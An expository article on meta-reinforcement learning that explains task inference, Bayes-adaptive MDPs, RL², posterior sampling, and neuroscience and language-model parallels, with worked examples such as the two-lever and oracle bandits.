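# Task inference in meta-reinforcement learning when the reward function changes between episodes

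## Agents that must find out what they are rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Usually the rule that determines the reward stays the same throughout, so the agent needs no way to identify it. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains one agent across many tasks, often with different reward rules, so that the agent learns to adapt quickly to a new task. If the agent isn't told the rule, it has to infer it from experience.

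*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal at an unknown point on the rim. It gets several attempts at the same goal, then a new goal is drawn at random and the agent starts afresh. If reward comes only on arrival, a good strategy is to walk to the rim, follow it until the reward comes, remember the spot, and go straight there on every later attempt. With a radius of one unit, the first attempt takes about 4.1 units of walking on average (one to reach the rim, then half the circumference), and each later attempt takes one. Beck and colleagues point out that a standard algorithm that starts from nothing may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal position.

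### The basic vocabulary

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here its position. An *action* is what it does next, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts the whole problem in one package: the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rule for choosing a starting state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, whatever path led there.

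A *task* is one setting of the reward function and the dynamics (the rules of movement). It is drawn at random, with probabilities given by the *task distribution*, and is not shown to the agent. In the circle, the dynamics never vary, so a task is a goal position. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end or a time limit. A *lifetime* is the stretch of one or more episodes over which the agent keeps its memory.

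Learning then happens at two speeds. The *outer loop* is the slow training process that uses returns from many lifetimes to change the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. The *inner learner* is the process by which the trained agent adapts within a lifetime, using its memory while its weights stay fixed. In the circle example, the outer loop trains the agent to search the rim and remember what it finds. Through the inner learner, the agent finds out that the goal is in the north-east this time.

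In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tried a richer version of the same problem. Their agent moved through small, randomly generated mazes, which it saw only as camera images. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, with penalties of 0.04 for each time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Each lifetime had two episodes with the same maze and target. On mazes outside the training set, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second run was no longer than the first. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's random initial weights. Even the best agent occasionally forgot where the target was and kept searching.

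### When the reward function changes

"The reward changes between episodes" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters.

In the standard setting, the reward function stays fixed for a lifetime of several episodes and changes only between lifetimes, when the agent also loses its memory. The circle and the mazes both work this way. Evidence about the reward function therefore stays valid throughout a lifetime. For example, a goal found in the first episode is still there in the last.

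In a harder setting, the reward function changes between episodes while the agent keeps its memory. A well-known example from neuroscience is the two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to a particular one of two places, and each place gives a reward with some probability. If each pass through the task counts as an episode, these probabilities occasionally switch between episodes without any signal, while the agent still remembers earlier passes. The place that gave more rewards over the last ten passes may therefore no longer be the better one.

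The reward function can also change in the middle of an episode. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) studied this with a "restless bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among several arms, each with its own unknown payout. In the restless version, the odds on two arms shifted during a run of 100 pulls, slowly in some runs and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which only from the pattern of past rewards.

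Training only on fixed rewards does not teach an agent when to recheck a goal it remembers, because rechecking would only lower its return. Good results in the standard setting are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform in either of the harder settings.

Papers in this field use the same terms for different things. Duan and colleagues call a lifetime a "trial", while Wang and colleagues call it an "episode" and use "trial" for a single choice. For instance, Wang and colleagues describe a navigation problem in which the goal moves at random every episode. This is the standard setting, though it sounds like the harder one, because the agent's memory resets whenever the goal moves.

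### Agents that do not need to infer the task in memory

Some agents receive their goal as an input. If the agent in the circle is given the goal's coordinates, it still has to learn how to reach any given place, but it doesn't have to search for the goal. The set of tasks can be identical in the two cases. They differ only in whether the agent sees a label identifying its task, and hiding that label makes exploration worthwhile.

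Other agents must find out what they are rewarded for, and they do so by changing their weights. The landmark method is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat as the start of the gradient-based family in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Its outer loop looks for starting weights from which a little training on a new task's data improves performance substantially. A MAML agent in the circle would collect some attempts, update its network, and try again with the new weights. A memory-based agent can change its behavior during its first attempt, because each new observation and reward immediately alters its memory. Hoppmann and Scholz consider *RL²* the first landmark of the memory-based family.

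### From Bayesian reinforcement learning to recurrent agents

Researchers treated unknown tasks as something to infer long before deep learning. Bayesian reinforcement learning starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. The current probabilities are called the *belief*. In the circle example, the belief is initially spread evenly around the rim. When the agent walks along a stretch without finding the reward, the probability there drops to zero and the rest of the rim becomes more probable. When it reaches the reward, the belief shrinks to a point. The best policy chooses actions based on the belief, valuing both the reward an action brings and the information it gives about the task. Adding the belief to the state gives a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Duan and colleagues trace this approach to Feldbaum's 1960 dual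 control theory, called "dual" because the controller steers both the state and its own estimate of the state. Feldbaum already recognized that dynamic programming solves the problem in principle but is usually impractical.

As *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains, meta-RL replaces the search over all possible policies with a search over the weights of a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from step to step. It scores each candidate set of weights on sampled tasks. If the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, the trained network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return for that task distribution. In practice, neither condition is guaranteed.

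Parts of the method existed before 2016. According to Wang and colleagues, Schmidhuber and others seem to have introduced the term "meta-RL" in 1996, without using neural networks. In 2001, Hochreiter and others showed that a recurrent network could learn new functions with its weights fixed if it received the correct answer to the previous question at each step. In 2016, two groups working in parallel replaced the correct answer with the last action and the last reward, and trained the weights by reinforcement learning.

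Duan and colleagues compared their trained agent with hand-designed bandit algorithms. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the agent collected an average total reward of 6.7, against 6.6 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical method that is Bayes-optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent collected less than the Gittins method, 438.9 against 463.7. When they instead trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it caught up. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

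Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with structure that an agent could exploit. One of their bandits had eleven arms. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount encoding which arm gave 5. The agent had five pulls. Pulling one of the ten ordinary arms at random yields 1.4 on average, while the informative arm yields only 0.55, so a greedy agent never pulls it. The trained agent pulled it first and then received 5 on each remaining pull, for an average total of 20.55. Testing the ordinary arms one at a time, and staying with the one that gives 5 if it turns up, would average 11.

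That experiment shows an agent giving up reward to find out what its task is. The weights were frozen at test, so anything the agent learned about a new problem had to be in its memory. In other bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, and performance fell to chance.

### The prefrontal cortex proposal

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), by some of the same researchers, suggests that brains work this way too. On the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and so strengthens the connections behind actions that turned out well. But activity in the prefrontal cortex also tracks recent choices, recent rewards and the values of the options, which suggests a second learner there.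 The paper proposes that the dopamine system trains this second learner. In the outer loop, dopamine slowly adjusts connections over many related tasks. The inner learner is the prefrontal network's ongoing activity.

The theory rests on three premises: the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about actions and rewards, dopamine tunes the network's connections, and the animal meets a series of related tasks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their co-authors ran six simulations based on these premises. One recreated an experiment from the 1940s in which Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of them covering food, with six trials per pair. At first the monkeys learned slowly which object covered the food, but after long practice they needed only one trial per pair. The simulated network learned to do the same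 with pictures, though the curve showing this averages only the 14 networks out of 50 that reached top performance. In another simulation, the network's effective learning rate within a task was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to change its weights, which is good evidence that learning within a task and learning through weight changes are different algorithms.

Simulations show that the mechanism could work, but animal experiments have given mixed results on whether brains use it. The most direct support comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023), in which mice chose between two water spouts whose odds of reward changed every 60 to 80 trials. Blocking one major form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, slowed the improvement that mice normally show over weeks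 of sessions, but had no detectable effect on mice that were already expert. Silencing the region's activity in experts, however, largely removed the influence of past rewards on their choices. These results fit the theory's prediction that slow learning occurs through changes in connections and fast learning through neural activity, although the groups were small (about five mice each) and other forms of synaptic change remained possible.

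The role of dopamine is in more doubt. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes mice on a two-step task. Stimulating dopamine neurons just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Stimulating or inhibiting them at the moment of the outcome, when the natural dopamine response was largest, did not affect the next choice. Rewards seemed to matter as information about which place was currently more likely to give a reward. That fits task inference well, but it fits less well with a variant that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had also simulated, in which dopamine itself signals reward to the prefrontal network. The rival model in the mouse study keeps the recurrent network and its fast inference, but trains the network to predict observations and leaves reward-driven learning to a separate circuit.

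More recently, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from four rats as they learned that a foraging patch depletes with use and recovers once the animal leaves. Late in learning, prefrontal activity reset as a rat travelled to a new patch, before the rat could have learned from any reward that the patch had recovered. The recordings show the learned rule in the network's activity, but they don't show what trained the network.

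### The same idea in language models

Large sequence models now apply this idea by improving from feedback in their context, the text they are currently working with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for a language model that improves by reading a growing record of its own states, actions and rewards, with no change to its weights. The context replaces the recurrent network's memory. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that once required purpose-built training, and that it is hard to say how far this is genuine meta-learning.

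Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested six models on four benchmarks in the simplest arrangement, where the model reads raw records of past attempts and their rewards. Flipping the rewards, randomising them or leaving them out barely changed the rate of improvement. By contrast, the recurrent agents of 2016 dropped to chance without their reward input. The comparison suggests that a model can improve over a series of attempts without inferring what it is rewarded for. Often the model also has no trustworthy reward to read. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, call estimating the reward a central challenge, since a deployed model typically has no access to the right answer, and they have to construct a stand-in for it.

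### Two open questions

All of these agents become adaptable through an outer loop that selects for return on the training tasks, but different objectives can produce the same return. If the target in every training maze is a red block, an agent that learns to find whatever is rewarded will get the same return as one that learns to find red blocks. Selecting for return therefore does not determine which of these objectives the inner learner acquires.

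The other question is how far an inner learner's adaptability extends beyond the tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on bandits with linked arms, where knowing one arm's payout probability gives the other's, did worse on bandits with independent arms than agents trained on independent arms did. The inner learner had learned to assume that the arms were linked, and it applied that assumption to bandits where it was false.

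## Setting up the tasks and working out the best possible behaviour

An agent trained on linked arms goes on assuming links because its training tasks had them. So before choosing a network, the designer has already settled a good deal about how the agent ought to behave. Most of these decisions appear in the *outer objective*, the quantity that the outer loop maximises. In the general form that Beck and colleagues use, it is

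J(θ) = Σₘ p(m) · E[ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H−1) | m, θ ]

where θ stands for the agent's weights, m for a task and p(m) for that task's probability. A lifetime has H episodes, numbered from 0, and G(k) is the return of episode k. Only episodes from number K onwards count. E[…] is the average over everything that chance decides within a lifetime, including the agent's own random choices.

### The designer's choices

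The task distribution p(m) is the agent's prior. Tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. The designer needs only a procedure that generates tasks at random, not explicit probabilities. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, trained agents on 100 tasks and evaluated them on 1,000 others. Because the objective is an average, common tasks count more than rare ones, and a strategy that is usually good but occasionally terrible can score as well as a consistent one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, warn that strategies trained this way ignore risk, which makes them brittle if the training tasks are an imperfect model of the real world. They add that a designer who wants the agent to have some capability must work out which property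 of the tasks would produce it, and that they knew of no adequate formal language for doing so.

A longer lifetime also makes more exploration worthwhile, because the agent has more time to use what it finds out. *RL²* adds up discounted rewards over the whole lifetime as if it were one continuous run, so a low discount factor has much the same effect as a short lifetime. However, *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes bandit agents that explored even though their training gave no credit for rewards in later episodes, so exploring could not benefit them. They chose randomly at first and more consistently as they gained experience, with no appreciable loss of performance. Exploration by a trained agent therefore doesn't prove that its training rewarded exploration. Perhaps these agents explored because choosing at random among arms that look equally good doesn't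 reduce the expected reward and still produces information.

The agent normally keeps its memory between episodes and loses it when the task changes. Duan and colleagues also gave their agent a flag marking the end of each episode. They tried wiping part of the memory at each episode boundary and found no improvement. Wiping all of it would make each episode a separate lifetime, so nothing the agent learned in one could help in the next. Similarly, in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, shortening the history available to the agent cut its reward sharply, and below a certain length exploration did not emerge.

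K is the number of free episodes at the start, in which rewards don't count towards the agent's score. With K = 0, every reward counts, so the agent has to balance learning about the task against collecting reward. With K above 0, the agent can use the free episodes entirely to learn about the task, and can take risks that would otherwise lower its score. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. If early episodes are free, the best plan may be to search every drawer before cooking. Otherwise, it may be better to look for utensils while the water boils, and to make do with worse ones. In the simplest version of MAML, K = 1 and H = 2, so the agent collects data in the first episode and is scored on the second, but higher values are common. A variant of *RL²* makes early episodes free by having the outer loop treat their rewards as zero. This helps when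 small immediate rewards would otherwise discourage exploration, but it also leaves the outer loop with fewer rewards to learn from.

Finally, the designer decides whether the agent receives its rewards as an input. Normally, the agent sees the current state, its last action and its last reward at every step. Ortega and colleagues note that a separate reward input is unnecessary if the reward can be determined from the agent's actions and observations, but that otherwise the designer must supply it. Sometimes reward is available only in training. For example, the maker of a robot chef might fit its laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratches and water damage to compute the reward, but customers' kitchens would not have them. According to Beck and colleagues, work on this setting assumes that the agent can identify the task without reward, and the tasks differ only in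 their dynamics. If the tasks differ only in what they reward, and the agent's other observations don't reveal the difference, an agent without a reward input cannot infer the task.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

For the agent, the task is a part of the state that it can't see. The usual name for such a problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. This one is simpler than most, because chance picks the hidden part once, at the start of the lifetime, and it then stays the same. The belief b gives each task m a probability b(m), starting from the prior p(m). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and ends up in state s′. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

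b′(m) = b(m) · Pₘ(s′, r | s, a) / Σⱼ b(j) · Pⱼ(s′, r | s, a)

Here Pₘ(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of getting reward r and next state s′ after taking action a in state s, if the task is m. The numerator is large for tasks that were already plausible and made the outcome likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The agent's policy does not appear in this formula because the agent chooses its actions without seeing the task, so the choices themselves are no evidence about the task. Humplik and colleagues show that two agents with different policies should therefore reach the same belief if they have the same history. The policy still matters for exploration because it affects which evidence the agent collects.

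A Bayes-adaptive MDP treats the pair (s, b) as the state. Its outcome probabilities average those of the individual tasks, weighted by the belief:

P(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σₘ b(m) · Pₘ(s′, r | s, a)

Nothing in this new problem is hidden, since the agent can see its state and, in principle, calculate its belief. Ordinary planning therefore applies. Write Vₙ(s, b) for the highest expected return available with n steps of the lifetime left. It satisfies the Bellman equation

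Vₙ(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) · [ r + γ · Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) ]

where V₀ = 0 and the sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r. The term r is the immediate reward. The term Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) is the value of the position the agent reaches, and because this position includes the new belief, the equation already accounts for the value of information. It needs no separate bonus for exploring. At the end of an episode the state returns to a starting state, while the belief carries over and n continues to count down.

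A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. When K = 0, it achieves the highest possible value of the outer objective, apart from differences in how the two formulas discount. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) stress in *VariBAD* that such a policy reduces its uncertainty only as far as doing so raises expected return within the lifetime, so it may never learn many facts about the task. On average it can't do better than an agent that knows the task from the start, and the difference between their average returns is what it loses by having to infer the task.

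### Two levers

For example, suppose that a machine has two levers. In task A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever does so with probability 0.2. In task B, these probabilities are reversed. The two tasks are equally likely and the state never changes, so the agent only has to track its belief b that the task is A. Wang and colleagues trained agents on bandits of this kind, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium one, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one.

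Say the agent pulls the left lever and gets nothing. This happens with probability 0.2 in task A and 0.8 in task B, so

b′ = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

One failure has taken the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.2. The same calculation gives the other possible results of a first pull:

| Result | Probability in task A | Probability in task B | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
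| Left fails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right pays | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right fails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A payout on the left or a failure on the right multiplies the odds on A by 4, and the other two results divide them by 4. The agent can therefore reduce its history to one integer, the number of results favouring A minus the number favouring B.

The table also shows that both levers are equally informative, so exploration has no role here. Whichever lever the agent pulls, it gets a result favouring A with probability 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B, and its belief moves by the same amount. The future term in the Bellman equation is therefore the same for both levers, and they differ only in immediate reward. The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6b for left and 0.8 − 0.6b for right, so the Bayes-optimal policy is greedy. It pulls left if b is above 0.5, right if b is below 0.5, and either lever if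 b is exactly 0.5.

This policy earns 0.5 on average on the first pull and 0.68 on the second. Over ten pulls it earns about 7.21, compared with 5 for random pulling and 8 for an agent that knows the task. An agent can thus reach the best possible score here without giving up reward for information.

The result depends on the prior. If training used task A 99% of the time, the odds on A would start at 99 to 1. The Bayes-optimal agent would then keep pulling left until failures outnumbered payouts by four. This loses a lot of reward when the task is B, but B is so rare that the loss barely lowers the average.

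### Paying for information

Exploration does help in the eleven-arm bandit of Wang and colleagues, where a randomly placed target arm gives a reward of 5, the nine other ordinary arms give 1, and the eleventh arm reveals the target by giving a tenth of the target's number. We can call this problem the *oracle bandit*. Suppose the agent has ten pulls instead of the original five and rewards are undiscounted.

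If the agent asks first, it receives 0.55 on average from the eleventh arm and then 5 on each of the nine remaining pulls:

0.55 + 9 × 5 = 45.55

If the agent instead tries the ordinary arms in order and the target is arm j, it receives 1 on each of the first j − 1 pulls and 5 on each of the other 11 − j, for a total of 54 − 4j. Since j averages 5.5, this strategy earns 32 on average. A compromise, in which the agent guesses once and then asks only if that guess is wrong, earns at most 42.44. Asking first is optimal.

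On the first pull, asking yields 0.85 less than an ordinary arm, which yields 1.4 on average. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the length of the lifetime. With only one pull, the agent should choose an ordinary arm, because it will have no chance to use the answer. With two pulls, asking is already better, with an expected total reward of 5.55 compared with 3.2.

The best action also depends on the agent's belief about which arm is the target. Suppose the agent knew that the target was one of three particular arms. Trying them in turn would earn 46 on average over ten pulls, while asking would earn at most 45.9. With four candidates, trying them in turn would earn 44 and asking would earn more than 45. A fixed rule such as "always ask first" or "explore for two pulls" would choose the wrong action in some of these cases. Solving the Bellman equation gives the best action in each case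 because it compares the actions separately for every belief and number of remaining pulls.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Both examples can be solved exactly because their beliefs take a very simple form. Ten pulls of the two levers can produce more than a million histories, since each pull has four possible combinations of lever and result. But these histories lead to only 11 different beliefs.

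Most problems can't be reduced this way. In the largest bandit that Duan and colleagues tried, with 50 independent arms and 500 pulls, the agent has to count payouts and failures separately for each arm. There are roughly 10¹¹⁶ possible sets of counts, too many for any computer to work through. The Gittins index avoids this by scoring each arm separately, but it is Bayes-optimal only when the arms are independent and the discounted rewards continue forever. It wouldn't help in the oracle bandit, where one arm carries information about the others.

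The best possible behaviour is harder to work out outside bandits. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the designer often can't describe the possible reward functions and dynamics with a known set of parameters. Even if the designer can, the Bayesian update may still be too hard to calculate. And an agent with a perfectly correct belief would still have to plan over every belief it might later hold. Beck and colleagues report that even Bayesian methods designed to scale may work only with discrete states. Researchers therefore look for ways to avoid solving the Bellman equation directly.

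### Posterior sampling

One popular shortcut is *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, named after William Thompson, who introduced it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes it as a heuristic. The agent draws one task at random from its belief, takes the action that would be best if that were the true task, updates the belief and draws again. It draws a new task for every pull in a bandit, but in an MDP it usually draws one at the start of an episode and follows that task's best policy until the episode ends. The agent still needs a belief, but it only has to solve an ordinary MDP.

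In the two-lever problem, posterior sampling pulls the left lever with probability b. If the first pull takes the belief to 0.8 in favour of one task, the agent then pulls the better-looking lever only 80% of the time. Its second pull therefore earns 0.608 on average, compared with 0.68 for the greedy policy. The randomness doesn't help, because both levers are equally informative.

In the oracle bandit the loss is much larger. The best arm in every task the agent could draw is an ordinary one that pays 5, so posterior sampling would never pull the eleventh arm. It would try the remaining candidates one at a time and earn 32 on average, the same as searching in order. Wang and colleagues saw this behaviour when they gave Thompson sampling the true prior.

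Several other papers use similar problems to expose this weakness. In *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020), one of 100 arms always gives no reward but shows the agent the rewards of all the others. Many bandit algorithms ignore this arm because they choose arms by their likely rewards and don't consider the information gained. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a version in which a language model does the sampling. The model is prompted to write out a bandit problem that fits what the agent knows so far, with the winning arm chosen at random from those still possible. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) compares Thompson sampling with agents that deliberately seek information. In one of its problems, one state in a chain reveals what the agent needs to know. The most broadly informed of the information-seeking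 agents headed for that state, and the number of episodes it needed to learn the best policy hardly grew with the number of states.

Posterior sampling can also be inefficient when no action serves only to gather information. In the circle example, it would walk to one sampled point on the rim and, if the goal wasn't there, try another in the next episode. The Bayes-optimal agent would search along the rim. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two strategies on a small grid with a hidden goal, over six episodes of 15 steps. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. Posterior sampling needed all six episodes to reach that level.

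Thompson sampling doesn't explicitly weigh what exploring would gain against the reward it gives up, so it ignores how much time is left. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) points out that with one step left, the greedy choice is optimal and Thompson sampling explores too much. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against using it when time is short and a fairly good action is already available. In bandit experiments by Duan and colleagues with 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned 64.5, less than a purely greedy rule (78.0) and much less than the Gittins method (85.2). With 5 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 402.0, ahead of the greedy rule (380.6) and close to the Gittins method (405.8).

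Over a very long run, posterior (Thompson) sampling can overtake the Gittins policy. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* notes that the Gittins policy may stop pulling the best arm after a finite number of tries and so never identify it. This is reasonable under the objective for which the Gittins policy is optimal, because distant rewards count for little. If all rewards count equally, the Gittins policy performs far worse than posterior sampling, so a policy is Bayes-optimal only for a particular objective and prior.

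### Why a perfectly trained memory agent is Bayes-optimal

Meta-RL also avoids solving the Bellman equation, by training an agent with a memory to maximise the outer objective directly. Ortega and colleagues argue that if this training succeeds completely, the agent will be Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

They start with prediction. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses, and each lifetime uses a new coin with an unknown bias. After each toss, its loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the result. The network never sees the bias, so it must make the same prediction after the same tosses, whichever coin produced them. Its average loss is lowest if the probability it gives to each sequence x matches how often that sequence occurs across all the coins:

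P(x) = Σₘ p(m) · P(x | m)

The best prediction for the next toss is the average of each possible coin's probability of heads, weighted by the current belief. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

Ortega and colleagues call the training samples "Bayes-filtered", which the two-lever example illustrates. If the agent pulls left first in 1,000 training lifetimes, 500 of each task, the lever fails in about 100 of the A lifetimes and 400 of the B lifetimes. The agent has the same history, and hence the same memory, after all 500 failures, so it has to follow the same policy. Since 80% of these lifetimes are task B, pulling right earns more on average, and the outer loop favours weights that make the agent pull right after a failure on the left. Bayes' rule also gives 80%, but here the figure comes from how often each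 task occurs among the training lifetimes with that history.

The same reasoning applies to every later decision. For any history, the best action under the Bellman equation is the one with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the tasks and weighted by the agent's belief in each. The problem is harder than with coin tosses because the agent's actions determine which histories it sees. In the training procedure that Ortega and colleagues outline, the agent therefore starts by acting at random and gradually becomes greedier as its estimates of future reward improve. This lets it try actions that look poor at first, such as pulling the eleventh arm, before it settles on a policy.

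The conclusion holds only if training maximises reward. Suppose instead that the outer loop trains the agent to predict what an expert who knows the current training task would do. By the same argument, a perfectly trained agent will then carry out posterior sampling, choosing each action with the probability that an expert would take it, averaged over its belief about the task. An expert on the oracle bandit already knows the target and never asks, so an agent trained on the expert's choices would never learn to ask.

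When Ortega and colleagues train an agent with the expert method, the agent chooses the actions and the expert supplies only the correct answers. If the expert acted, its choice of the left lever would reveal that the task was A. An agent trained on such histories could wrongly learn to treat its own past choices as evidence about the task.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The network must be able to represent the optimal strategy, and its memory must be able to hold everything relevant from the history. The memory must start each lifetime in the same state, so that earlier tasks don't affect the agent's initial belief. Training must include enough sampled tasks, and the outer loop must find the optimum. Ortega and colleagues call this last condition "a very strong assumption". It failed in the 50-arm bandit, where the same network did better when trained to copy the Gittins method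 than when trained by reinforcement learning. The guarantee also applies only to tasks drawn from the training distribution.

Beck and colleagues give one reason why the outer loop can fall short. Exploring brings no extra reward until the agent has learned to use the information it finds, but the agent can't learn to use information it never collects. The robot chef, for example, has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it has found them. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) also says that agents like *RL²* may struggle where exploration takes many steps and looks very different from exploiting what the agent already knows. Hoppmann and Scholz add that recurrent agents are very sensitive to their initial weights, the choice of training algorithm and the length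 of history their memory captures. How close trained agents come to the optimum therefore has to be tested, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this on prediction and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

Even if training succeeds perfectly, maximising return determines only how the agent behaves on the histories that come up in training. It doesn't force the memory to store the belief in its simplest form. In the two-lever task, one number is enough, but a network could keep separate counts for each lever and act identically. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different starting weights can produce different internal states. The agent's behaviour on histories that never occurred in training, especially longer ones, depends on how well the network generalises.

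## Choosing how the agent keeps track of the task

An agent that can't calculate its belief exactly needs to replace it with a summary of the lifetime so far that lets it choose different actions in different tasks. In every design below, a neural network learns to produce or use such a summary, and its weights stay fixed at test time. The designs differ mainly in the signal from which the network learns which parts of the past matter. This signal can come from return, task labels, predictions of rewards, or estimates of how good each action is.

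### Return alone: RL²

Duan and colleagues used one recurrent network both to keep track of the task and to choose actions. At each step, its 256 recurrent units combine the state, last action, last reward and end-of-episode flag with the previous hidden state, and an output layer turns the new hidden state h into a probability for each action.

The loss contains nothing but the outer objective. In its simplest form, the policy gradient that trains the weights is the average over many lifetimes of

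Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (Rₜ − Vₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Rₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the lifetime, and Vₜ is a second network's prediction of Rₜ. Actions that led to more reward than predicted become more likely. Because Rₜ includes reward from later episodes, the update can reinforce a good search in the first episode for the reward it makes possible in the second. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, a related but more stable method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

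RL² is attractive mainly because it is simple. At test time the designer just runs the network on a new task. The method needs no task labels or model of the environment, and it works unchanged when the agent sees only part of the state, as in the camera mazes. It can also do well in short lifetimes. In 2016, Duan and colleagues tested it on random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. Over 10 episodes it collected a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes it fell behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for an optimistic form of posterior sampling. Duan and colleagues suspect that longer lifetimes make the outer loop's problem harder.

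Return gives the network little to learn from, because it measures how well a lifetime went but not what the network should have remembered. RL² also usually trains *on-policy*, meaning each update uses fresh experience from the current policy and then discards it. *Off-policy* methods reuse old experience, but they are hard to combine with a recurrent agent. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried one such combination in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* and could not get reasonable results.

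Early scores for RL² may understate its performance. When Rakelly and colleagues reimplemented it with a newer training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), it did much better than earlier papers had reported. Later versions often replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which can access any stored step directly instead of compressing the past into one hidden state. However, it still can't access steps outside its context window.

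### Task labels in training: the belief network

The designer usually knows which task each training lifetime uses, because the designer's own program generated it. Humplik and colleagues used this information to train a separate *belief network*. It reads the history τ of states, actions and rewards, and outputs probabilities for the task label w, such as the position of the goal. Its loss is

−log b(w | τ)

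averaged over training histories, where b(w | τ) is the probability it gave to the correct label. This is the loss from the coin-toss example with a task label in place of a toss, so it is lowest when the network's probabilities match the correct belief. The designer never has to calculate that belief.

The policy receives the current state and the activity of the belief network's last hidden layer, which holds more detail than the output probabilities. Humplik and colleagues stop the policy's gradients from changing the belief network, so the network learns only to identify the task. Because a correct belief doesn't depend on which policy produced the history, the belief network can learn from old experience in a replay buffer. It doesn't need a label at test time.

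In 2019 the method beat every agent without labels on four control problems with sparse rewards, where most steps give no useful feedback. These included making a simulated cheetah run at an unknown speed and guiding a rolling robot by noisy rewards. Humplik and colleagues also compared several kinds of label in Numpad, where a rolling ball must visit tiles on a 3 × 3 grid in a secret order and remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. Labels that described the sequence worked best. An arbitrary task number, the actions of an expert trained on that task, or a learned task code also helped, although agents trained on expert actions or learned codes overfitted more to the training sequences.

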